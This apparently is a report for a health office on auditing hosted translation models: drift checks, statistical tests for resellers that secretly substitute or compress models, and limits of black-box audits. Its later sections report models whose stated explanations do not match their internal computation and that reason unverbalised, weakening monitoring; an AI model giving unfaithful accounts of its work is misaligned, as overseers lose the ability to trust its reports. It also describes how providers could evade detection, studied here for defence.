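The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If two tokens each appeared half the time at first and the model hasn't changed, three new answers will all be the same one time in four, which gives a distance of 0.5. Otherwise they will split two to one, which gives a distance of about 0.17. The average distance is 0.25 for an unchanged model, compared with 0.5 if one of the tokens no longer appears. Using a single prompt would therefore raise far too many false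 alarms, and averaging over five prompts makes the two cases easier to separate.

The researchers tested the method on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. It gave the altered model a higher distance than the unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival method that also needed only the returned text was right 61% of the time at that price, and 88% for $67.

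They then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, including Together AI's Mistral endpoint. The company's changelog confirmed the redirect.

The office can use this method only if the API accepts a temperature of 0 and returns the first token the model produces. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject the temperature setting, and the method failed on two of Amazon's endpoints because the model's reasoning was hidden. The method is cheap to run, but an alarm is only a reason to run a proper test, because it doesn't show whether the translations have become better, worse or neither.

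### Comparing many ordinary outputs

Another approach needs no special prompts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured simple features of each text, such as its word count, its number of long words and how positive its language was, and compared these features between two collections of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For word counts, this test finds the length at which the share of shorter texts differs most between the collections. If 40% of the old texts have fewer than 150 words but 55% of the new ones do, the difference at 150 words is 15 percentage points.

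Word count worked as well as much more complex features. To see how small a change it could detect, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from an older model with texts from its successor. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count almost always detected a 3% difference in the mixture but never a 2% difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2% difference in 84% of comparisons. The test also detected changes to hidden instructions. When the researchers told Llama 3 in the system prompt that it was the "darkest and saddest" model, its book reviews became measurably less positive, although a single review looked normal.

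For two collections of n texts each, the largest difference has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is 1.3 percentage points for 22,000 texts but 25 points for 60, a more realistic number for the office. With 60 texts, the office would detect a large change, such as a model that has begun to shorten leaflets, but would miss most others.

Translation length also depends mainly on the source, so the office should divide the length of each new translation by the average length of earlier translations of the same leaflet. If it tests several features at once, it needs a stricter limit for each one. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the overall limit by the number of tests. With five features and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each feature is 1%.

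### A weekly check on fixed leaflets

The office can combine these ideas in a check that costs little and takes no staff time in a normal week. Since it compares the model with its own past, the leaflets don't have to be new to the model. The office can use 12 that it excluded from its quality test because they had already appeared in Ukrainian, choosing ones with many doses and time limits, and keep its unpublished leaflets for testing a replacement. It should leave out any whose published translation the model seems to have memorised, because a small update might not affect them. (All the figures for this check are illustrative.)

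1. When the service starts, a script translates each leaflet 50 times over two weeks, at different hours. These 600 translations are the baseline.
2. Every week, the script translates each leaflet five times, once each working day at varying hours, with the prompt and settings recorded in the log.
3. A program checks every output for refusals, comments, missing numbers, foreign characters, unusual length and a changed model name.
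4. An open-weight judge on a contractor's machine scores the translations, since a hosted judge could itself change.
5. The script compares the week's average score with the baseline average.

At 2,140 output tokens per leaflet and $10 per million tokens, the output would cost about $13 for the baseline and $1.30 for each weekly check.

If nothing has changed, the true difference is zero on every leaflet, so the s_doc term drops out of the standard error and an extra run helps as much as an extra leaflet. If scores for repeated translations of a leaflet have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the average of 60 translations has a standard error of 3.5/√60, or 0.45 points. The calculations below ignore the baseline's own error, which is much smaller. The baseline still needs so many runs because any chance error in it would shift every later comparison in the same direction.

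Next, the office has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, an unchanged model passes each check with a probability of 0.95. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year of independent weekly checks is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The office would have two or three false alarms in a typical year, and its staff would soon learn to ignore alarms. To prevent this, the office can use the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 5%/52, or about 0.1%. Or it can set the threshold at 1% and check each alarm by translating all the leaflets five more times, accepting the alarm only if the new average is also beyond the limit in the same direction.

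| Rule | Difference that raises an alarm | False alarm within a year | 1.5-point drop caught in a given week | 2-point drop caught in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no retest | 0.89 points | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% threshold, no retest | 1.49 points | 5% | 51% | 87% |
| 1% threshold, confirmed by a retest at 1% | 1.16 points | 0.3% | 60% | 94% |

The retest gives fewer false alarms than the strict threshold and detects more real drops. If the model stays the same, the retest requires another 60 translations about once every two years. The rule has a 60% chance of detecting a lasting 1.5-point drop in any one week, and a 94% chance of detecting it within three weeks.

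A retest can also miss a fault that was brief or affected only some servers, so the office should record unconfirmed alarms and look for clusters. If the program finds a dangerous error, such as a missing dose or a line of Thai, the reader should check that leaflet the same day, whatever the average score, and the office should hold back new leaflets until she has.

### After a confirmed alarm

The cause may be in the office's own system. Before blaming the provider, the office should compare the saved request with the one in its log and check whether anyone has updated the script or its library. It should also have the judge rescore 50 saved translations from the baseline. If those scores have changed, the judge or the software that runs it has changed too.

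Next, the office can check the provider's changelog and status page for the dates in question. A published redirect or fault may explain the alarm, but the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing changed, as Anthropic's faults went on for weeks before the company identified them. The office can also send the provider the request numbers of a few affected translations and ask about them.

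Whatever the cause, the office has to find out whether parents would receive worse leaflets. The reader should score old and new translations of the same leaflets without knowing which are which. If she finds no difference, the office can record the change, set a new baseline and continue. If the new translations are worse, or if the provider confirms that it now serves a different model, the office should repeat the test on the hard paragraphs before it publishes anything else. The weekly check can't identify the new model. That requires a comparison with a separately run copy. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) explains that even an honest provider's undocumented settings can look suspicious in such a comparison.

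When the provider announces a model's retirement, the office should also translate its four reserve leaflets several times with both the old model and the proposed replacement before the endpoint closes. It can't get more translations from the old model after that, but the reader can compare the two sets at her own pace.

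## Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names

The weekly check compares an endpoint's outputs with its own earlier outputs, so it can't detect a substitution that was in place from the first day. To detect one, the office needs outputs that it knows came from the advertised model, and a test of whether the endpoint's outputs differ from them by more than chance.

### Why a seller might serve a different model

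Large models are expensive to run, and customers see only text. A seller can save money by sending requests to a smaller model or by compressing the advertised one. The usual form of compression, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer chips. Some companies quantize openly, and the practice is deceptive only when they let customers believe they are getting the full version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed changes that could affect the output.

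Unofficial resellers have the same incentive and less to lose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't, without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

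The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

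It is uncertain how many of the 11 mismatches were really substitutions. Two matched models more expensive than the ones advertised, which a seller has little reason to supply. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a rival method, found that LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight mismatches.

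On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning, but they could not confirm it. The resellers might also have shared a supplier, since their scores were nearly identical. An endpoint can therefore pass an identity check and still give bad medical answers, so a health office needs to test its quality as well.

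### One verb, counted 400 times

Suppose a reseller offers the office its chosen model at a discount. To check that the reseller serves that model, the office can test it with "Wash your hands", which can be translated with different Ukrainian verbs. It sends the sentence 200 times each to the developer's official API and the reseller, with the same prompt and settings. *Мийте* appears in 120 of the official API's answers and 90 of the reseller's (illustrative figures).

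If both endpoints run the same model, the best estimate of how often it uses *мийте* is 210 in 400, or 52.5%. The office divides the observed difference by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.0

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about three times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.003). This assumes that the answers are independent, which would be false if an endpoint stored an answer and returned it again.

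This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. A low p-value doesn't show why the outputs differ. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of *мийте* from 60% to 78% without any change of model. Conversely, a different model might use *мийте* just as often, so the test needs to cover more than one verb.

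### Comparing whole texts

Gao and colleagues extended the idea to whole outputs with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be two reference outputs for the same prompt, b and b′ two outputs from the endpoint, and k a measure of how similar two texts are. With E for the average over many such pairs:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

If both sides use the same model, two outputs from different sides are on average as similar as two from the same side, and D is zero. In the simple case of the verb count, k is 1 when two answers use the same verb and 0 when they don't. D is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sides' verb frequencies, as *AgentProv* (2026) explains for a similar test of how models choose software tools. If all other verbs are counted together, D is (0.60 − 0.45)² + (0.40 − 0.55)² = 0.045.

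Longer outputs are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. The test, Model Equality Testing, works as follows:

1. The tester collects about ten outputs for each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the reference and the endpoint, with the same settings.
2. A program calculates D.
3. It shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint" at random, recalculates D, and repeats this many times.
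4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling works because the labels would be arbitrary if both sides ran the same model. In simulations with short continuations of Wikipedia passages, the test detected quantized and watermarked copies in a median of 77% of trials. It always detected swaps between 13 different models, except for some within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

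The researchers then tested 31 Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. They accepted either of two legitimate versions, with parameters stored at 32 or 16 bits, and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company. The results are now too old to guide a buyer.

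### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Ten outputs per prompt is an unusual pattern of use. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but they also need the advertised model on their own machine. For each prompt, the local copy writes 100 answers. It then scores all 101 by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each token stands, averaging the logarithms of those positions. The endpoint's answer gets a rank between 0 and 1:

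r = (L + U × E) / 100

L is the number of local answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 local answers score lower and there are no ties, r is 0.62.

If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the advertised model considers unlikely will produce too many high ranks. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the ranks from n prompts are spread, where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest:

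ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

For four prompts, ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are almost evenly spread and give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 are all high and give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on three small models, allowing 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of answers produced by a 4-bit copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The rank test averaged between 39% and 64%, depending on the model, and the MMD test between 21% and 63%. Neither reliably detected 8-bit copies. For two of the models, the rank test flagged them about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. An 8-bit copy may translate almost as well as the original, but checking this requires a quality test.

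The rank test also tolerates small differences in format. The MMD test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial because its API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

*DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD test needs only text samples, while the rank test needs the model's token probabilities. The MMD test can therefore use an official endpoint as its reference, but an outsider can use the rank test only for open-weight models.

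### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, Fang and colleagues use obscure facts. Most models know the boiling point of water, and if a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. In between are questions that one model always answers in the same way, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. GPT-5.4, for instance, consistently gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. The test doesn't depend on whether that is correct. The method, called knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), works as follows:

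1. The official endpoint proposes obscure facts with numerical answers, in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming.
2. A program asks it each question several times, with varied settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. It usually also drops those that a cheap model answers identically.
3. It asks the official endpoint all the remaining questions again, counts how many answers have changed, and calculates p₀, a 99% upper limit on the true rate of change.
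4. It puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones.

If the reseller gives k different answers to n questions, the p-value is the chance of at least k differences when each question has a probability p₀ of producing one:

p = P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 224 questions remained, and the official endpoint changed about three of its own answers. That makes p₀ about 4.4%, so the test raises an alarm at 16 or more differences. One reseller's answers differed on 12 questions, so it passed. Another's differed on 30, which would happen less than once in a million tests if p₀ were the true rate.

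Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. They called a substitution economically relevant if the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a lower one. The method detected all 155 of these substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. By the calculation used earlier for 300 clean leaflets, the false-alarm rate could still be up to 17%. Another 28 controls in September 2026, also with no false alarms, lower that limit to about 7%. The binomial formula treats the questions as independent, but the program sends them ten at a time, so one bad response could affect several answers.

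The method is meant to identify the model, not to detect compression, and it flagged none of nine quantized endpoints. Fingerprints also go out of date. After 179 days, one of 11 official endpoints had changed so much that it no longer matched its own fingerprint, and an honest reseller of that model would have failed the test too. The tester should therefore question the official endpoint again shortly before testing a reseller. One test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

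In a survey of six resale platforms, seven of 28 endpoints failed, and six of the seven claimed to be Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version failed on one. But Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so a high price does not guarantee that an endpoint serves the model it names.

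### When only some requests go to another model

A seller can also send some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. In this illustrative example, the advertised model uses *мийте* 60% of the time and the substitute uses it 30% of the time. The last column gives the number of answers needed from each endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

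| Requests sent to the substitute | Share of *мийте* | Difference | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 30 points | About 40 |
| Half | 45% | 15 points | About 170 |
| One in ten | 57% | 3 points | About 4,200 |

The reseller's 90 in 200 could therefore mean that it sent half of the requests to a substitute model. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the difference in frequency is proportional to ρ, and the MMD, a squared distance, is proportional to ρ². At 10% substitution, the MMD is a hundredth of its value at full substitution.

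Knowledge questions also become less effective when the endpoint sends only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the substitution rate had to reach between 15% and 55%, depending on the models, for Fang and colleagues to detect it 95% of the time.

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, avoids much of the dilution by counting individual answers that don't fit the advertised model. It needs that model's downloadable parameters. A local copy reads each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. In the handwashing example, the surprisals of *мийте*, *помийте* and *вимийте* are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and the model's own choices would average 0.90. An answer with *вимийте* is therefore 1.40 more surprising than average at that point. Adding up these differences over an answer and dividing by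 their expected spread gives a standardized score:

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model expects at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. All three depend on the temperature T, which the tester may not know. The rest of the method deals with that problem:

1. The program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero.
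2. At that temperature, it counts the answers with a score above 3.
3. Beforehand, the tester has run the local copy with 16 to 19 acceptable combinations of settings and found, for each, the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time. The highest of these counts is the threshold.
4. A larger count raises an alarm.

If an honest seller uses an unusual temperature, all the answers shift together, and the first step largely removes that shift. A substitute model adds a few answers that remain odd at any temperature. For long answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was five answers scoring above 3 out of 200. If 20 of the 200 came from a substitute and half of those scored above 3, the count would be at least ten, even if none of the other 180 did.

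The researchers measured false alarms on 26 real endpoints that they judged honest, and none had a rate above 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the method used 200 requests to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. With 400 requests, it did so at least 70% of the time in 14 combinations. In the other two, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. For long answers from one deployment of that release, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when that deployment supplied a quarter of the answers.

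When the researchers required the MMD and rank tests to accept the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution at all. The researchers adapted both tests themselves, so the comparison may understate how well they perform, but dilution makes the direction of the result plausible.

### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Some APIs return a short summary of a model's reasoning with its answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose hiding a mark of the model's identity in that summary. Their system, SUMMARK, needs the provider's cooperation before the service starts. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. Later, the auditor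 needs only the key, the model's advertised name and a summary. For a summary of T tokens, C of them on the advertised model's list, the score is:

Z = (C − μ(T)) / σ(T)

The auditor has already estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ from other summaries written by the named model. A score on the wrong side of the threshold suggests that another model wrote the summary.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in trials where half of the summaries came from a substitute model. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the system caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of the substitutions, depending on the subject matter. Translating the summaries into a second language and back cut the average to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the advertised model 63% of the time.

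The method certifies only the summary, so if a different model translates the leaflet, a valid mark gives no information about the Ukrainian text. The office could not set up such a scheme itself, but a large customer or a regulator might require one.

### Honest differences that look like substitution

Two endpoints can run the same model and still produce different text. Fang and colleagues showed this with five models under six configurations, most of which added retrieved documents, a higher temperature, or a role such as customer support. The model was always the advertised one. The MMD test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, LLMmap in 19, and KBF in none. The outputs did differ, but a tester who took the MMD alarms as proof of substitution would have wrongly accused the seller in those 29 trials.

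KBF can also give a wrong result. When a system prompt asked for approximate answers, 20% of one endpoint's answers differed, and it failed the test even though it served the model it named. The conversion software described earlier can drop or alter a system instruction, so it might have a similar effect on any of these tests.

Some sellers also apply penalties that make a model less likely to repeat tokens. *API-TAIL* includes such penalties among its acceptable settings, because without them its false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. With them included, it still flagged a seller that openly added its own system prompt in at least 79% of trials. Some of these differences matter to the office even when the seller is honest about the model. A leaflet must repeat a medicine's name exactly, and a repetition penalty could push the model towards a different word.

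Before interpreting an alarm, the tester should make the two endpoints' outputs as comparable as possible by sending both the same full prompt and settings, removing spaces at the start and end of each answer, and cutting all answers to the same length. The tester should also collect a second batch from the official endpoint as a control and compare it with the first. If the test often finds a difference between these two batches, it is reacting to ordinary variation.

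### Choosing a reference

The choice of method depends mainly on what the tester can use as a reference.

| Method | Reference | Requests in the main tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (MMD) | Local copy or official endpoint | 200–250 | Alarms caused by honest settings |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Local copy | 100 | Misses most 8-bit copies |
| KBF | Official endpoint | 105–681 questions, ten per request | Does not detect compression |
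| API-TAIL | Local copy | 200–400 | Can miss the model's previous release |
| SUMMARK | Provider's cooperation in advance | One summary at a time | Does not cover the answer itself |

For an open-weight model, the office can ask its contractor to run the published parameters, which gives it a reference that no seller controls. For a closed model, it has to trust the developer's official endpoint as the reference. A reseller that passes the check is then serving something similar to what the developer serves, which may itself be a quietly compressed version of the model.

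When the official endpoint is in doubt, an outsider can make only weaker comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier outputs from the same endpoint as the reference. The office could use the baseline for the weekly check, but with any earlier outputs it can't tell whether the advertised model produced them. If the developer also sells the model through a cloud company, the office can compare outputs from the two endpoints, although both might run the same altered copy. Stronger proof, from cryptography or special hardware, requires the provider's participation.

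A provider that recognises a test may also treat it differently from ordinary work. Fixed public questions are the easiest to recognise, so Fang and colleagues generate new ones, which they can phrase as everyday requests. The rank test works with ordinary prompts, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method. None of the five studies used translation as its test task. A translation has to follow its source, so two models' translations may be more alike than their essays or conversations, and the published detection rates may overstate how well the tests would work on leaflets.

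If the office still wants the discount, it can send 25 leaflet paragraphs to the reseller ten times each and to the official API 20 times each, which also provides the control. The contractor can run the MMD test on the translations and add a set of knowledge questions. If the reseller fails, the office should check the settings, repeat the test on another day and ask the reseller for an explanation before concluding that it substituted another model. The office can also decline the offer without finding out the cause. If the reseller passes, the office's reader should still check its translations of the 30 hard paragraphs.

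## What testing from outside cannot show

Suppose model B translated every hard paragraph without a wrong dose, and the office chooses it. Its weekly scores are steady, and its outputs match those of the developer's official endpoint. The office now has good evidence about how the model translates the leaflets it sent. It still doesn't know which texts the model learned from, what the provider adds to the prompt, which machines run the model, or how the model would translate a very different leaflet.

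### One error, several possible causes

In March, the model translates "at least four hours" into Ukrainian as "every four hours". Any of several causes could produce the same Ukrainian sentence. The training data may contain many leaflets with the second phrase, the provider may have added a hidden instruction to write briefly, a faulty server may have handled the request, or the software may have picked an unlikely token.

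Repeating a request helps narrow down the cause of a translation error. If the error returns in 45 of 50 runs, it is probably not a one-off result of random sampling. If a clearer prompt removes the error, the tester has a fix but still doesn't know the cause, because the new wording could have overridden either a habit from training or a hidden instruction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tester who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, for example by examining a filter apart from the model behind it.

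Comparing large collections of outputs can show that a hidden instruction has changed, but it doesn't reveal the wording, and it misses an instruction that was there from the start. Similarly, a model that passes every test for memorised translations may still have been trained on the texts.

### Texts that nobody has tested

Casper and colleagues note that a tester cannot guarantee how a system will behave on every input from a finite number of requests without adding assumptions. Suppose 20 yes-or-no properties of a paragraph affect its translation, such as whether it contains a negation, a decimal number or an abbreviation. They combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, and the office's 270 paragraphs cover at most 270 of those combinations. The office's failure rates are therefore a reasonable guide to another leaflet on fevers, but a much less reliable one to its first leaflet on insulin.

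A provider can also treat some prompts differently. Let q(x) be the share of requests with prompt x that go to a substitute model. The customer then receives the answer y with this probability:

P(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) × P_advertised(y | x) + q(x) × P_substitute(y | x)

Zhu and colleagues allow q to depend on the prompt and on the customer's earlier requests. If q is zero for every prompt in a test, all the answers are genuine, and no statistical method can detect the substitution. This can happen even if the provider is not dishonest. It might openly send long texts to a different model, and a test with single sentences would then not show how whole leaflets are translated.

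### What researchers have found inside translating models

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and the software converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. Anyone who has the parameters can read the numbers at every layer, change them and see how that affects the output.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for English inside Llama-2, an open-weight model whose training text was about 90% English. They gave it four French words with Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for it to translate. They used the logit lens, which converts the numbers from a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English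 equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the last layer.

Wendler and colleagues think the model's middle layers represent concepts in a form that happens to be closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They consider this more likely than the model translating into English first and then into Chinese.

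Some of the English found in models' internal states may come from the measuring method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states while models processed questions in various languages. The logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods, which favoured the languages of the task. One of those, the tuned lens, can hide an English stage that exists, because researchers train it to predict the final layer's output. In word-translation tests, English was also a stronger competitor in Llama-2 than in two more multilingual models.

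Languages can share internal representations even in a model trained without English. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English as 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on four languages without English. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept. In the 12-layer models, including the one without English, features in the middle layers responded to many languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language.

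Anthropic's researchers have traced features in one of the company's own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They worked as follows:

1. They trained a more readable replacement model, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the original.
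2. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced the answer.
3. They changed those features in the original model to check that the answer changed as predicted.

Features for "opposite" and for smallness were active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language itself. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the correct language each time. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. English still had a special position, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, only 20 were active for all three prompts, and only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

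Giving the opposite of a word is much simpler than translating a leaflet. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested whether whole-sentence translation also passes through a shared representation, or interlingua. If it does, a model's score for a pair of languages should depend on its skill in each language separately:

BLEU(source, target) ≈ a + b × skill(source) + c × skill(target)

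The researchers measured skill in each of 18 languages, including Ukrainian, with a multiple-choice knowledge test. A formula based on skill in the source and target languages explained 73.9% of the variation in BLEU for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.0% for Aya 23 8B. Adding the product of the two skills as a term raised Llama's figure to 74.1% and left Aya's unchanged. Skill in the target language mattered more than skill in the source language, though this may partly reflect how BLEU works. A correlation like this can't reveal a mechanism, so the researchers also looked inside the models and found that many components that affect translation also affect tasks in a single language.

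*Translation Heads* divides translation into two jobs, which are writing in the right language and keeping the meaning. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. To find the heads that matter for each job, they did the following:

1. They gave the model five example translations and a new sentence.
2. They spoiled the examples, either by putting the translations into other languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language.
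3. They ran the spoiled prompt again, but gave one head the average output it had produced with good examples.
4. They measured how far this raised the probability of the correct next token.

Fewer than 1% of the heads stood out, and the heads for language were mostly different from those for meaning. The researchers then switched some of them off in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. With 1% of the language heads off, translations out of English mixed several languages within a sentence. Without the meaning heads, the model often repeated the source or translated it badly. When translating into English, the model still wrote English in both cases, but the quality fell.

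### Why these findings may not hold for a closed model

The office can't inspect its hosted model, so it can't confirm that a Russian phrase in a Ukrainian leaflet came from a failure of the language heads. What researchers learn about one model may not be true of another. Llama-2 and the more multilingual models differ in how strongly English shows up. Harrasse and colleagues found a rise and fall of shared features in their 12-layer models but not in their four-layer ones. Anthropic's researchers found more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

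The choice of method also affects which components look important. An earlier study had ranked Llama-2's attention heads by their importance for translating single words. When Lasnier and colleagues re-examined the model, their method identified four of that study's top five heads, but the head ranked first had almost no effect. Most of this research used single words or sentences and fairly small models, while the office sends 600-word leaflets to models that may reason before they answer. The findings are a useful source of hypotheses about a hosted model, but only someone with access to its internals can test them.

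### Whether the displayed reasoning explains a translation

Some hosted models show their reasoning or a summary of it, but this text may not reflect how the model produced the translation. Suppose the reason given in a summary for choosing *не раніше ніж* ("no sooner than") is that it preserves the minimum interval between doses. That may be the actual reason, or it may only be a plausible account of a choice that other processes produced.

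Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. One pathway in the model computed the approximate sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to do the calculation by a different process.

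This explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written before a translation can affect it, because each token depends on the earlier ones, but the model may do much of its reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Structured reasoning added little in the translation experiments by Rajaee and colleagues, so a long written record of drafting and checking may have little to do with the quality of the translation.

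A summary is further removed from the translation. In their work on SUMMARK, Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that a provider produces the two separately. If so, the office could be reading one model's description of another model's work.

The office can test a stated reason by changing the detail it refers to. Suppose a summary attributes the feminine word *лікарка* ("doctor") to the name Olena in the previous paragraph. The office replaces "Dr Olena Bondar" with "Dr Bondar", checks that no other clue to gender remains, and translates each version 50 times. If *лікарка* appears, say, 48 times with the first name and 47 without it, the name was probably not the reason. If the count falls from 48 to 5, the name clearly matters, but the test doesn't show how the model used it. Casper and colleagues caution that methods like this, which alter the input, often misidentify causes.

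Displayed reasoning is still worth reading. If it mentions that "drops" has two meanings, the office's reader knows to check that word, whether or not the remark influenced the translation.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish audits by what the auditor can see. The last column below applies their levels to the office's problem.

| Level of access | What the auditor can do | Possible use for translation |
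|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Score leaflets and look for wrong doses |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as token probabilities | Measure how close the model came to a wrong dose |
| White-box | Read and change the parameters and internal states | Look for the components that lose a "not" |
| De facto white-box | Run the same analyses on the provider's machines, without copying the parameters | The same search, with less risk of a leak |
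| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Check whether test leaflets were in the training data |

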